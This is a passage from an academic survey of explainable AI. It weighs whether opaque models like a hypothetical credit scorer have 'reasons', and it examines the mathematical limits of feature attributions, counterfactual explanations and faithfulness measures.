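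The belief-desire form makes an explanation short enough to use. When a council bans tall buildings, it is more helpful to know that the council wants to protect local recreation and believes the ban will do so than to have scans of its members' brains from before the vote. Prediction then provides a check on the explanation. If the stated factors produced the decision, they should produce it again when the same facts recur. Prediction isn't enough by itself, because an exact copy of the network would predict every output without explaining any of them.

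Zerilli argues that an assessor usually has what she needs once both features are in place. If a tool treated a prisoner's Hispanic heritage and a sibling's conviction for union picketing as signs of criminality, those two "beliefs" would be enough to challenge the score in court. If a classifier labelled a dog a wolf because there was snow in the photograph, anyone could see that this was a bad reason. Zerilli claims only that such an explanation lets someone who already knows about sentencing, lending or telling dogs from wolves judge whether a decision was right, not that it makes the decision right.

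However, an explanation can have both features and still mislead the assessor. This happens in the case where the fee for Lucie's late payment pushed her bonus out of SmartCredit's range. The explanation "It believes that late payers are bad risks" lets the assessor predict her low score and the score of every other customer whose fee displaces a bonus. A lending expert would probably accept that belief as reasonable. But the network had in fact left out part of her income, which no lender would defend.

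Zerilli allows that some cases call for a deeper explanation, such as when a system malfunctions or relies on a correlation that nobody understands. Asthma, for example, is correlated with recovery from pneumonia because doctors treat asthmatic patients more aggressively, but the correlation looks absurd to anyone who doesn't know this. The bank can't tell that Lucie's case is one of these until somebody has looked more deeply. A better reply would be that the explanation stops matching SmartCredit's behaviour once the tests are varied enough. If the network is given a file with a late payment and no fee, the score doesn't change. The result then depends on which files people think of testing. Zerilli's own standard is that the explanations should predict no worse than those human decision-makers give, but Zerilli concedes that it may be impossible to measure how well those predict.

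Zerilli also tolerates some explanations that cite a feature the model doesn't take as input. For example, an explanation might cite race when the model uses only criminal history and age, both of which correlate with race. Zerilli calls this misleading "in some measure", but valuable as long as it predicts the scores. For an assessor, though, it matters a great deal whether a system used a prisoner's race or a criminal record that reflects past discrimination, because the two complaints are different and have different remedies.

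### What Herbert needs to know

A more practical argument for giving reasons is that someone who acts on a model's output may have to answer for the result. In *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) imagine Herbert, a human-resources manager filling an important management post. If Herbert rejects April because she is a Black woman, people can rightly blame him, and she can take him to court. If a fully automated system ranks her last because of her race and sex, and nobody could have foreseen it, there may be no one to blame, which philosophers call a responsibility gap. Baum and colleagues want to close this gap, partly because a manager who expects blame will take more care, and partly out of justice to April.

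Their remedy is often to have a person make the final decision. But people are responsible for what they do only if they know enough about what they are doing, and Herbert learns very little from a bare ranking. So he needs an explanation of the system's recommendation, and Baum and colleagues think that a reason explanation is especially well suited to him. The argument is most persuasive when Herbert's judgment differs from the system's recommendation. Each may have information that the other lacks, and a recommendation that is optimal given the system's data may be terrible given all the available information. Suppose the system ranks Ben first because he ran a shop for ten years, and Herbert knows that the shop went bankrupt. Herbert can connect the two facts only if he knows what the ranking is based on.

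This shows what Herbert needs, but it doesn't show that the system can provide it. *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* (Taylor 2023) raises a similar difficulty for people who want a legal right to explanation, since their motives require something that may be impossible to extract from an automated system. In the example about Ben, Herbert doesn't strictly need the system's reasons, because it would be enough for him to know that the ranking depends heavily on years of management.

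A false reason would also leave Herbert worse off than no reason. Suppose the explanation cites April's lack of experience, but the ranking depended on her race. Herbert reads her CV, finds her experience a little limited and rejects her in good faith. Baum and colleagues point out that people are responsible for an action under a description, so Herbert may be responsible for rejecting April but not for discriminating against her. By that standard, the false explanation recreates the responsibility gap that they wanted to close.

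### Graff's objection

In *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, Graff (2025) denies that a black-box model has reasons to give. Graff argues, explicitly against Zerilli and against Baum and colleagues, that neither of the two main families of views about what a motivating reason is applies to XAI.

On causal and dispositional views, a person's motivating reason depends on the states that led to the action, or on how the person is disposed to act. The officer's belief that Lucie paid late caused the refusal, and without it the officer would have approved her. SmartCredit also has causal states and dispositions, so these views may seem easier for defenders of XAI to use. Graff objects that a motivating reason also involves a normative attitude. The officer treats the late payment as counting against the loan, and it is unclear how the states of a black-box model could ground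 such an attitude. Smoke causes a smoke alarm to sound, and the alarm is disposed to sound whenever there is smoke, but it doesn't regard smoke as a good reason to sound. SmartCredit is far more complicated than a smoke alarm, but anyone who thinks this complexity allows it to have a normative attitude has to explain how.

On interpretative views, a reason explanation makes sense of a decision by showing it in a positive light from the decision-maker's own perspective. Whoever provides the explanation should be able to answer further questions about why the decision-maker took the decision to be right. If Lucie asks the officer why one late payment matters, the officer can reply that people who forget small bills often forget large ones, and that the bank wants its money back. If she then asks why it outweighs ten years of punctual rent, the officer will have an answer to that too, though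 perhaps a poor one. A feature-attribution score for "late payment" contains no such answers. The bank could add that late payments were associated with low scores in the training data, but this only explains how SmartCredit came to behave as it does. Interpretation also has to start by assuming that the decision-maker has recognisable concerns and beliefs, and Graff thinks that black-box models fail this condition as well.

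Graff concludes that causal explanations suit XAI better, and that talk of reasons may create false expectations and lead users to rely on the systems too much. A doctoral thesis of March 2026 repeats this objection and adds a broader one about moral reasons. In *Decision-makers without Reasons*, Graff draws on Wittgenstein to argue that existing AI systems have no moral reasons because they don't share our "form of life".

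The causal branch of the objection is more a challenge than a proof. Someone with a functional theory of attitudes could say that to treat lateness as counting against a loan is to mark people down for it, weigh it against other facts, and disregard it on learning that it is irrelevant. SmartCredit does the first two. It can't do the third, since nothing Lucie told it would change how it treats late payments. Its programmers could retrain it, but then they would be the ones who had changed their minds. So even on this generous theory, SmartCredit doesn't obviously have a motivating reason, though the theory gives some idea of what a system would need to have one.

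Zerilli can resist both branches by rejecting some of their premises. Zerilli attributes to machines only functional analogues of beliefs and desires, which play the same part in interpreting a machine as beliefs and desires play in interpreting a person. If attributing them is useful, nobody has to decide what beliefs really are, so Zerilli can deny that anything inside the network must ground a normative attitude. As for recognisable concerns, the interpreter attributes whatever beliefs and desires would make sense in a human doing the same task, and for a credit scorer these are easy to recognise. The norms by which people judge the decision can come from the assessor, who knows what prudent lending is.

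These replies keep the explanations useful but give up the claim that the late payment was SmartCredit's own reason. If its "belief" is whatever a person in its place would have believed, the explanation gives a reason a person might have acted on. Zerilli also accepts that an explanation that doesn't treat the model as an agent can serve just as well, if it is brief and predicts accurately. "SmartCredit believes that late payers are bad risks" and "SmartCredit gives late payers lower scores" predict the same scores, and Lucie could object to either on the same grounds. The talk of belief also invites people to expect more of SmartCredit, for example that there is some answer to her question about the rent, and Graff thinks these expectations are false.

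### Doing without the model's reasons

Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, hold that justification is a better goal than explanation. They think an effective explanation has to supply motivating reasons (the model's own), which post hoc methods are supposed to provide but can't. A justification needs only normative reasons (good ones). They compare justification to the work of an American appeal judge, who usually asks only whether there were errors and whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound, without trying to discover the trial judge's true motives. Similarly, people could judge a system for allocating donated organs by whether the distribution of benefits and harms is ethically acceptable.

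Babic and colleagues also argue that understanding a system doesn't guarantee trust in it. They imagine an allocation rule that is simple, transparent and fair, except that it cuts a patient's chances by a tenth for driving a red sports car. Understanding that rule would make people trust it less. Conversely, people have trusted paracetamol for decades without fully understanding how it relieves pain, because they trust the trials and the agencies behind it.

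The proposal fits the allocation of organs better than it fits Lucie's complaint. If a clerical mix-up caused the refusal, the bank might still have a good reason to refuse her, such as her low income, but it would owe her an apology. The analogy with the appeal court is also weaker than it looks, because a trial judge who has given reasons in one case has to reconcile them with the next decision, while explaining a network's output doesn't constrain its later outputs.

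### Reasons that people hold themselves to

Defenders of machine explanations often reply that people are no better. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, worry that critics hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard, perhaps because they overestimate how transparent human decision-makers are. Psychological evidence for this includes the "choice blindness" experiments of Johansson and colleagues. Participants picked the more attractive of two faces in photographs. The experimenter then used sleight of hand to show them the other photograph and asked why they had chosen it. Most of them noticed nothing and sincerely gave reasons for a choice they had never made. If people can invent reasons after the fact, it seems unfair to demand more of a network.

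Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, accepts the experiments but not the conclusion. People who state a reason often not only report on their own minds but also commit themselves to thinking and acting accordingly, and others criticise them if they don't. A recruiter who cites lack of experience when rejecting one applicant will have to explain later decisions that conflict with that reason. A stated reason can therefore become true of later decisions even if it was false of the first.

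Peters cites follow-up studies in support. When participants later saw the same two faces, they kept choosing the one they had given reasons for, not the one they had originally picked. In another experiment, people rated a political statement, and the experimenters then told some of them that they had endorsed the opposite claim. Many didn't notice the switch and defended the opposite claim. The change in their attitudes lasted at least a week, especially among those who had given reasons.

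A person who gives a false reason for a decision might begin to decide by that reason, but a black-box model does not change to match the output of the program that explains it. Peters imagines a system for predicting reoffending in a population where age, ethnicity and criminal history are correlated. The system uses ethnicity, but the explanation program reports that it used age. Because of the correlation, the report predicts the system's outputs fairly well, but it is false and will remain so until a programmer notices.

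The follow-up studies support only part of the argument. They found that people stick to a choice they have defended, but they don't show that the particular reason a participant gave, such as the face having kind eyes, guided any later choice. For the claim that people also act consistently with the reasons they give, Peters relies mostly on the observation that people seldom accuse each other of inconsistency. But outsiders rarely see enough of anyone's decisions to notice an inconsistency, and a recruiter who rejects Black applicants and cites inexperience can find some inexperience in almost any CV.

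Peters acknowledges that the effect also influences only later decisions. It may make the officer's "you paid late" a good guide to the decision on Lucie's next application, but if the explanation of this refusal was false, it remains false. Still, Peters argues only against the claim that human decisions are never more transparent than automated ones, and even a limited effect is enough to refute that.

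Maclure, another critic of the claim, argues that the difference lies in institutions. Courts, professional norms and colleagues can make up for the limits of individual minds, and a network has no equivalent. Peters agrees that institutions matter but thinks Maclure concedes too much by still treating a lone human as being as opaque as a machine.

Peters also argues that a human hunch can have a sound origin. A doctor may have learned a rule explicitly, practised it until it became automatic and then forgotten why it holds, though Peters notes that prejudices can become automatic in the same way. A network, by contrast, finds its own correlations. This contrast is less sharp for SmartCredit, which learned from the scores of human assessors. Its scoring patterns come partly from people who weighed reasons, although its training never included those reasons.

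When a doctor prescribes a flu medicine and mentions the patient's sneezing and headache, the patient assumes that the doctor will go on treating these as signs of flu. Peters suspects that people make the same assumption about a machine that produces the same sentence, and recommends telling them that it doesn't apply. This warning might make them trust the machine too little and reject outputs that are usually right.

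Peters still accepts XAI as a source of normative reasons: *Living with Uncertainty* (Peters 2024) argues against Koskinen that XAI can provide public reasons that justify the outputs of opaque systems, including those that scientists use. The two positions are compatible, because a consideration can support a conclusion whether or not anyone has made a commitment to it.

### Reasons as lists of numbers

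The explanations discussed so far concern whole decisions. Hornischer and Leitgeb (2025), in *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, attribute reasons to single neurons and calculate how strong those reasons are. They offer this as a first step towards the propositional description that Chalmers called for.

The reasons here are epistemic, or reasons to believe something. Black clouds are a reason to believe that it will rain, and a forecast of rain is another. Together they make a stronger case, while other evidence can count against rain. Because reasons seem to combine somewhat like forces, Leitgeb's theory represents each reason as a vector, a list of numbers that can be added to other such lists.

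The researchers choose a set of cases, such as photographs with their correct labels. They treat a proposition as the set of cases in which it is true, so "this is a picture of a 3" is the set of cases labelled 3. They then run every case through the network and record one neuron's activation for each, which gives a list they call that neuron's "reasons vector". A high activation for a case counts as support for the hypothesis that this case is the actual one.

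To turn the list into a change of belief, they start with a prior probability *b* for each case. They multiply it by *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power of the activation, and rescale the results so that they add up to 1. For a proposition A and a reasons vector *x*, the new probability is:

new probability of A = (sum of *e*^*x*ₖ · *b*ₖ over the cases *k* in A) / (sum of *e*^*x*ₖ · *b*ₖ over all cases *k*)

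The strength of the reason for A is half the natural logarithm of the factor by which the odds of A have changed:

strength = ½ log (new odds of A / old odds of A)

For example, a neuron might have activations of 2, 1, −1 and −2 for four of the bank's customers, who are all equally likely to be the one under consideration. The first two have paid late. Raising *e* to these powers gives about 7.39, 2.72, 0.37 and 0.14. These total 10.11 for the late payers and 0.50 for the others, so the odds of late payment rise from 1 to *e*³, or about 20. The strength is half the logarithm of *e*³, or 1.5. The probability of late payment rises from 50% to about 95%.

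The same neuron can also support other propositions. If the first and third customers have overdrafts, the odds of an overdraft rise only to *e*, and the strength is 0.5. Hornischer and Leitgeb see this as an advantage, because neurons in real networks often respond to several unrelated things. For a group of neurons, they add the vectors.

### Twenty neurons and a handwritten digit

Hornischer and Leitgeb tried the method on LeNet, a classic network for recognising handwritten digits, which they had trained to an accuracy of over 99%. They used 1,024 labelled images that LeNet hadn't seen in training. They found mostly weak reasons in the early layers and stronger ones in later layers. One neuron's support for the proposition that the image showed a 3 had a strength of 2.36, which multiplies the odds by about 112.

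They then tested whether the strengths predicted the effect of altering the neurons. For each image of a given digit, they changed the activations of the 20 neurons in a late layer that counted most strongly against that digit. Each activation *a* became *m* − 3*a*, where *m* was the neuron's average activation. For example, an activation of −2 in a neuron with an average of 1 would become 7. For every digit except 1, LeNet gave a different answer 100% of the time.

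In a harder test, the researchers used images of digits other than the target. They took the 20 neurons that counted most strongly for the target digit and changed each activation to *m* − 5*a*. The test succeeded only if LeNet then classified the image as the target. This worked about 60% of the time, except when the target was 3, 4 or 9.

In a similar test, a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, classified excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative. Altering ten of the 896 activations in its last layer turned 97.9% of its correct "positive" answers into "negative". The corresponding alteration for negative reviews changed the answer to "positive" 98.6% of the time.

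In the two digit tests, the 60% result is better evidence than the 100% result, because a random change to the neurons would seldom produce the particular digit the experimenters intended. A large enough change to 20 neurons might make an answer wrong whichever neurons were chosen, so the 100% result needs a comparison with neurons picked at random.

Hornischer and Leitgeb also trained a new LeNet with an extra penalty whenever the output neuron for a digit was only a weak reason for the proposition that the image showed that digit. The harder test then succeeded between 60% and 80% of the time for every digit, whereas six digits had previously fallen below 60%. Accuracy on ordinary images stayed above 99%. Under moderate adversarial noise, the new network classified 78.6% of images correctly, against 69.9% for an otherwise identical network. Under stronger noise, the figures were 44.6% and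 27.1%.

This result bears on part of Peters's argument, the claim that letting an explanation constrain a black box would make it less accurate. Here a measure of reasons shaped the network without reducing its accuracy, at least on a task as easy as recognising digits. But Hornischer and Leitgeb regulated the network themselves, during training, and LeNet didn't adjust its later answers to fit a reason it had given.

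### Evidence for whom?

Black clouds are a reason to believe that it will rain, but the person who sees them has that reason, not the clouds. Hornischer and Leitgeb say that having a reason for a proposition is a propositional attitude, so a neuron can be a reason in their sense without the network having any reasons. The question is who has the reason in the neuron's case.

The obvious candidate is the researcher, who chose the cases, the prior probabilities and the propositions. Even the four customers can be grouped into 14 propositions that are true of some and false of others, and the neuron has a strength for or against each. The neuron's activations don't single out "paid late" as the one that matters. The method can't tell late payment from overdrafts if the same customers in the sample have both. A more varied sample would help, but whatever proposition the researcher chooses, a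 rival does at least as well when all the cases are equally likely. If the proposition is true of ten cases, for example, the rival is the set of ten cases with the highest activations. That set may have no name in any human language, like the property S to which the stop-sign detector responded.

The strengths are also not specific to Lucie. The neuron's list covers all the cases in the sample, so its strength for late payment is 1.5 whichever file the bank runs, even that of a customer who has never paid late. A motivating reason for her score would have to be something about her own case, and identifying it requires knowing her activations and how the rest of the network used them.

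The later layers are the best candidate within the network. They may use the neuron's activation much as an observer would, as evidence of late payment to weigh against other evidence. The interventions on LeNet partly support this, because altering the selected neurons often moved the answer in the predicted direction. But they don't show that the later layers give each neuron the weight the formula assigns it.

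In some cases an explanation can't state a model's reasons. Suppose a neuron has activations of 2, 1, −1 and −2 and passes its total on unchanged. An engineer then doubles every weight leading into it and halves every weight leading out. All the credit scores stay the same, but the neuron's activations become 4, 2, −2 and −4, and its strength as a reason for late payment rises from 1.5 to 3.

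## What feature attributions and counterfactuals calculate

An engineer can double a neuron's strength as a reason, in Hornischer and Leitgeb's sense, without changing any credit scores. Feature attributions and counterfactual explanations, the most widely used XAI methods, avoid this problem because they depend only on which outputs go with which inputs. If two networks give every possible file the same score, these methods treat them alike, even if their weights differ.

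### Five methods and their settings

Let f be the model, x a customer's file and xᵢ one entry in it, such as monthly income. Gradient saliency measures how fast the output changes when that entry changes very slightly and the rest of the file stays the same:

gradientᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ at the file x

If an extra dollar of income would raise the score by 0.02 points, the gradient for income is 0.02. The gradient method needs no baseline and uses the smallest possible neighbourhood around the input. But a feature can matter a great deal and still have a gradient of zero. Suppose each dollar adds 0.02 points up to an income of $3,000, and further dollars add nothing. The gradient is zero for a customer with an income of $5,000, although their score would be 60 points lower if they had no income.

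Integrated gradients avoids this by comparing the file with a baseline x′, which might be a file of zeros or the average customer. The program turns the baseline into the real file in small equal steps, averages the gradient over the steps, and multiplies it by the total change in the entry:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

With a baseline of no income, the gradient is 0.02 for three-fifths of the way to the customer's income of $5,000 and zero for the rest. The average gradient is 0.012, and multiplying it by 5,000 gives a score of 60. When several entries differ from the baseline, their scores add up to the difference between the outputs for the input and the baseline, f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness.

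LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, fits a simple surrogate to the model around one input. The program makes thousands of altered copies of the input by switching off features at random, and runs the model on each copy. It then looks for the weighted sum g that best matches the results, counting the closest copies most. In symbols, it minimises

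sum over copies z of π(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]², where π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²)

Here D is a measure of distance and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood. A limit on the number of features keeps g short, and the weights in g are the explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a classifier that distinguished posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. LIME gave high weights to words such as "Posting", which has nothing to do with either subject but occurred almost entirely in the training data's atheist posts, a problem nobody would have guessed from the accuracy.

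SHAP adapts a formula that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its members. The features "arrive" one at a time in a random order. Each gets credit for the change in the output when it arrives, and its final score is its average credit over all possible orders:

φᵢ = sum over groups S without i of [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)!/d!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

Here d is the number of features, and v(S) is the output when only the features in S are present. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i. Because d features form 2ᵈ groups, programs usually have to estimate the scores from a sample. Shapley proved that only this formula meets a short list of reasonable conditions, including completeness and equal scores for interchangeable features. But the proof assumes that v is already defined, and a model cannot run on an input with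 missing features, so someone has to decide what it means for a feature to be absent.

One option is to fill the holes with values from randomly chosen customers. Another is to use only customers who match the file on the features that are present. Suppose that late payments and overdrafts always occur together, that half of all customers have both, and that a model gives a penalty of 1 for a late payment and ignores overdrafts. The first option gives Lucie's late payment a score of ½ and her overdraft 0. The second gives each of them ¼, because knowing about either one is enough to predict the penalty. In terms of the four claims about Lucie's late payment, the first option measures dependence, while the second also gives credit for information. Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey such choices in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* and describe a continuing dispute over which is right. One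 fault of the first option is that it can run the model on customers who could not exist, such as a 20-year-old who has held the same job for 30 years.

A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change v that would reverse the decision:

minimise ‖v‖ subject to decision(x + v) ≠ decision(x)

A counterfactual explanation depends on how the program is set to measure the size of a change. Suppose Lucie would have got her mortgage with $200 more monthly income or with one credit card fewer, and the program compares the raw numbers. If the file records income in dollars, having one card fewer is the smaller change, at 1 against 200. If it records income in thousands of dollars, the extra income counts as only 0.2, so the program gives that as the explanation instead.

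### Three rules with the same scores

Even with the settings fixed, very different models may produce the same scores. For example, a model might have two yes/no features, a late payment and a month-end overdraft, and output a penalty between 0 and 1. Lucie has both, and the baseline customer has neither.

| Rule | Penalty with one of the two | Penalty with both | Shapley scores | If Lucie clears one of them |
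| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both required | 0 | 1 | ½ and ½ | The penalty disappears |
| Either suffices | 1 | 1 | ½ and ½ | Nothing changes |
| Average of the two | ½ | 1 | ½ and ½ | The penalty halves |

Two features can arrive in only two orders. If the penalty requires both, the first to arrive adds nothing and the second adds 1. The late payment gets 0 in one order and 1 in the other, an average of ½. If either feature is enough, the first to arrive adds 1 and the second adds nothing, so the average is again ½. Under the third rule, each feature adds ½ in either order. The scores are correct in all three cases, but Lucie can't tell from them whether clearing her overdraft would remove the whole penalty or none of it.

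Integrated gradients also gives ½ and ½ for all three rules, if one extends them to fractions in the natural way, as x₁x₂, x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂ and (x₁ + x₂)/2. The plain gradients differ, at 1 and 1 for the first rule, 0 and 0 for the second, and ½ and ½ for the third. The zeros could easily persuade a reader that neither feature matters, although the second rule depends only on those two features. LIME can match either method's results. If the neighbourhood is so wide that all four combinations of the features count equally, the best-fitting weighted sum plus a constant gives ½ and ½ for every rule. If it is so narrow that the customer with neither feature hardly counts, the weights approach the plain gradients.

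The baseline matters as much as the width. Under the first rule, the overdraft gets the whole penalty if Lucie is compared with a customer who has a late payment but no overdraft. Sarpong and Commey use the same function, x₁x₂, to argue that two methods can disagree without either being wrong, because they calculate different things. This is fair, but it helps only readers who know what the program calculated, and they can't tell that from the scores alone. Sarpong and Commey therefore want researchers to report settings such as the baseline along with the scores. Methods also disagree outside toy models. Sarpong and Commey cite Krishna and colleagues, who compared six attribution methods on four tasks and found that the median correlation between two rankings of the same features was below 0.5.

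### A large score for an uninformative feature

A high score can also mislead people about the world outside the model. Lucie collects the rent from her flatmates and keeps it in her account until the landlord takes it. Suppose a model has to estimate customers' own savings from two entries, the account balance (x₁) and the amount they hold for other people (x₂). The balance is the signal (their savings) plus noise (the money they hold for others), and x₂ is the noise alone, so the perfect model is x₁ − x₂.

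Lucie has $900 of her own and holds $800 for her flatmates, so her balance is $1,700. The average customer has $1,000 and holds $300 for others, for a balance of $1,300. With the average customer as the baseline, SHAP gives her balance a score of +400 and the flatmates' money a score of −500. The scores add up to −100, and she has $100 less of her own than the average customer. The score for the flatmates' money is larger in magnitude, but in this bank the amount people hold for others (x₂) is unrelated to how much they have saved, so knowing only x₂ would not help anyone guess a customer's savings.

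Statisticians call x₂ a suppressor variable, meaning that it isn't predictive itself but improves predictions by letting the model remove noise from another feature. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) centres on such examples, including one in which x₂ only correlates with the noise in x₁. If that correlation is c, and the noise in x₁ has standard deviation s₁ while x₂ has s₂, the best linear model gives x₂ a weight of −c·s₁/s₂ for every unit of weight on x₁. If c is 0.8 and s₁ is twice s₂, the uninformative feature gets 1.6 times the weight of the informative one in magnitude. In medicine, for example, a disease may be related to blood pressure but not to age. A good model still has to take age into account, because normal blood pressure rises with age.

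Haufe and colleagues propose a formal requirement, the statistical association property. A method has this property if every feature it marks as important is statistically associated with the target, which here is savings. Gradients, integrated gradients, LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations all lack it. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) derived this result mathematically for most of the methods they studied in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*. According to *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), it is hard to estimate how often suppressors distort real explanations.

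The scores in Lucie's case correctly show that the function x₁ − x₂ depends on x₂, and a programmer looking for inputs to remove should keep it. But it would be a mistake to infer that x₂ is evidence about savings. An auditor could similarly be wrong to infer discrimination from a high score for ethnicity. Suppose an aptitude test underrates one ethnic group by 10 points, and a hiring model adds the 10 points back. Ethnicity then gets a high score because the model is correcting a bias. Counterfactual explanations can lead to a similar error. Lucie may conclude from one that she should report holding less money for other people, which would change the estimate but not her savings.

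Readable models are no safer. The model x₁ − x₂ is about as readable as a model can be, but a reader still doesn't know how the two entries are related in the bank's data. Haufe and colleagues recommend that researchers state which question an explanation should answer before designing a method for it. The existing method Pattern relates each feature separately to the model's output and would give the flatmates' money a score of zero. Pattern can therefore replace SHAP for a scientist looking for signs of savings, but not for the programmer, because the score leaves out an entry the model depends on.

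### An impossibility theorem

Lucie usually wants to know whether the model would have given her a higher score if her income had been higher. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that a positive SHAP score for income can be worthless as evidence that it would, even though that is the natural way to read it.

Their theorem covers every method that is both complete and linear, which includes SHAP and integrated gradients. Linearity here means that if a model just adds up separate functions of separate features, each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model. The user has two hypotheses about what happens to the output as one feature varies within a distance δ of its present value, for example that it rises or that it falls. The user must choose between them by looking at the attribution. Specificity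 is the probability of correctly keeping the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of correctly rejecting it when the second is true. Both are worst-case figures, for whichever model is hardest to judge. The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss achieves 50% on both. Always choosing the second hypothesis achieves 0% and 100%, respectively. No method of interpreting the attributions can guarantee better results than such guesses.

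The proof relies on two assumptions. The first is that the feature can vary continuously around its present value, and that the baseline includes some values outside the range in question. (The proof would also work for a feature with many separate values, but not for a yes-or-no feature.) The second is that, for any behaviour near Lucie's file, the class of possible models includes models that behave that way there and consist of two straight pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of a reasonable size meet this condition.

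A model with one feature, income, shows why the theorem holds. Lucie earns $2,000 a month, and the baseline is an income of zero. Two models both give a score of 500 at zero and 550 at $2,000, but around $2,000 the score rises with income in one model and falls in the other. By completeness, the attribution for income is 550 − 500 = 50 in both. A third model could be identical to the first around $2,000 but give 600 at zero, and its attribution would be −50. The sign of the attribution depends on comparing Lucie with someone who has no income, but she wants to know whether someone earning slightly more than she does would score higher.

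The theorem rules out two common inferences for complex models: from a positive score, that increasing the feature will increase the output, and from a score of zero, that the output is insensitive to the feature. The theorem doesn't apply to models known to be linear, or to the plain gradient, which Bilodeau and colleagues show is reliable for small enough changes.

The theorem concerns the worst case, but Bilodeau and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that attributions are more reliable for networks trained on real loans. They prove that, for suitable baselines, attributions for the very simple models axⁿ − x, with a drawn at random from a normal distribution, have the wrong sign more than a quarter of the time. They also report that SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in most of their experiments with trained networks.

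Their alternative is to run the model again on altered inputs, which is simple but can take many runs. Suppose we want to know whether any joint change of up to 5% in ten pixels alters a model's output by more than 1%. If the output cannot change faster than the pixels do, about 20,000 runs will detect such an effect over 90% of the time, with no false alarms. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together, so nobody could test all combinations of SmartCredit's 100,000 entries. But checking whether Lucie's score would have been higher without one late payment takes only one extra run.

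### Simpler models and narrower questions

One way to escape the theorem is to limit the models. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) work out how strict the limits must be. They call an explanation informative if it can rule out some pattern of outputs on other files that the decision alone left possible. Many explanations fail even this weak requirement. SHAP scores are uninformative if the model could be a decision tree (a branching series of questions) of any depth, but they become informative once the depth has a known limit. Gradients are uninformative for smooth functions in general, even if the function's steepness is limited. They become informative if the rate at which the steepness changes is also limited. Without that second limit, a tiny wiggle in the function at Lucie's file could produce any permitted gradient without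 changing any other customer's score.

Some programs that generate counterfactual explanations prove that no smaller change would have reversed the decision. Lucie then learns that the bank would refuse every file closer to hers than the one in the explanation, which is informative however complicated the model is. Most programs instead stop when they find a reasonably close file that passes, so Lucie learns only about that file. Neither kind of explanation implies that if she would have passed with $200 more income, she would also have passed with $300 more. For some complex models, the decision changes back a very short distance from the file in the explanation.

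Günther and colleagues conclude that an explanation should come with information about the complexity of the model. They also prove that if one explanation of a given kind is uninformative for a class of models, so is any finite number of such explanations. The result is limited because their definition counts only what a user can exclude with certainty. A bank that has seen 1,000 explanations could reasonably think some models much less likely than others, even if it couldn't exclude any of them. Günther and colleagues leave such probabilistic inference to future work.

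Other researchers keep the complex models and ask a narrower question. Scientists often average the size of a feature's SHAP scores over all their data and discard the feature if the average is near zero. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) examine this practice in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*. They construct a function that depends on a feature even though the feature's SHAP score is zero at every point in the data. SHAP runs the model on combinations of values that never occur in the data, and the outputs there can cancel the scores at the points that do occur. They propose shuffling each column of the data table separately before calculating the scores, so that the unrealistic combinations get scores too. If the average is then near zero, scientists can safely discard the feature, however complicated the model is. This guarantee is useful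 to a scientist who is choosing which measurements to take, but not to Lucie, who is concerned with a single file rather than the average.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions to individual features fail even for extremely simple functions when some features are correlated, and recommends scoring groups of features instead. In the example where the outcome requires both a late payment and an overdraft, one could give the pair a score of 1 and each feature alone a score of 0. Lucie could then see that removing either is enough to change the outcome.

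Correlated features also cause problems when a bank retrains its model. If late payments and overdrafts nearly always occur together, one copy of SmartCredit may rely mostly on late payments and another mostly on overdrafts, with equal accuracy. An explanation that ranks the same feature higher for both copies must be wrong about one of them. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) develops this argument into a computer-checked proof that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when features are correlated in this way. ("Complete" here means that the ranking orders every pair of features, not that the scores add up.) The bank can avoid the problem by ranking the two features as tied, or by letting the explanation change whenever it retrains the model. The second option seems more honest if Lucie is asking about the copy that refused her.

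### Faithful by which measure?

When methods disagree, users may ask which explanation is most faithful to the model. Researchers have proposed many measures of faithfulness, but *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that three well-known ones can contradict each other about the same decision.

Infidelity treats each feature's score as a prediction of how much the output drops when that feature is removed, and averages the squared errors. Sufficiency is the drop in output when only the top-ranked features remain. Comprehensiveness is the drop when those features are removed. Good explanations have low infidelity, high comprehensiveness and, confusingly, low sufficiency scores.

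In their example, a model has four features and an output of 20 when all are present. Removing only the first feature lowers the output by 12, and removing only the second, third or fourth lowers it by 3, 2 or 1, respectively. They compare three explanations and apply the last two measures to the top two features of each.

| Scores for the four features | Top two | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
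| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | First and second | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | Second and third | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | Third and fourth | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each measure ranks a different explanation best, and any two of the measures rank some pair of explanations in opposite orders. The first explanation exactly predicts the effect of removing any single feature, so its infidelity is zero. But the first two features do almost nothing by themselves, and the output falls from 20 to 1 when only they remain. The model isn't especially strange, since adding a feature never lowers its output.

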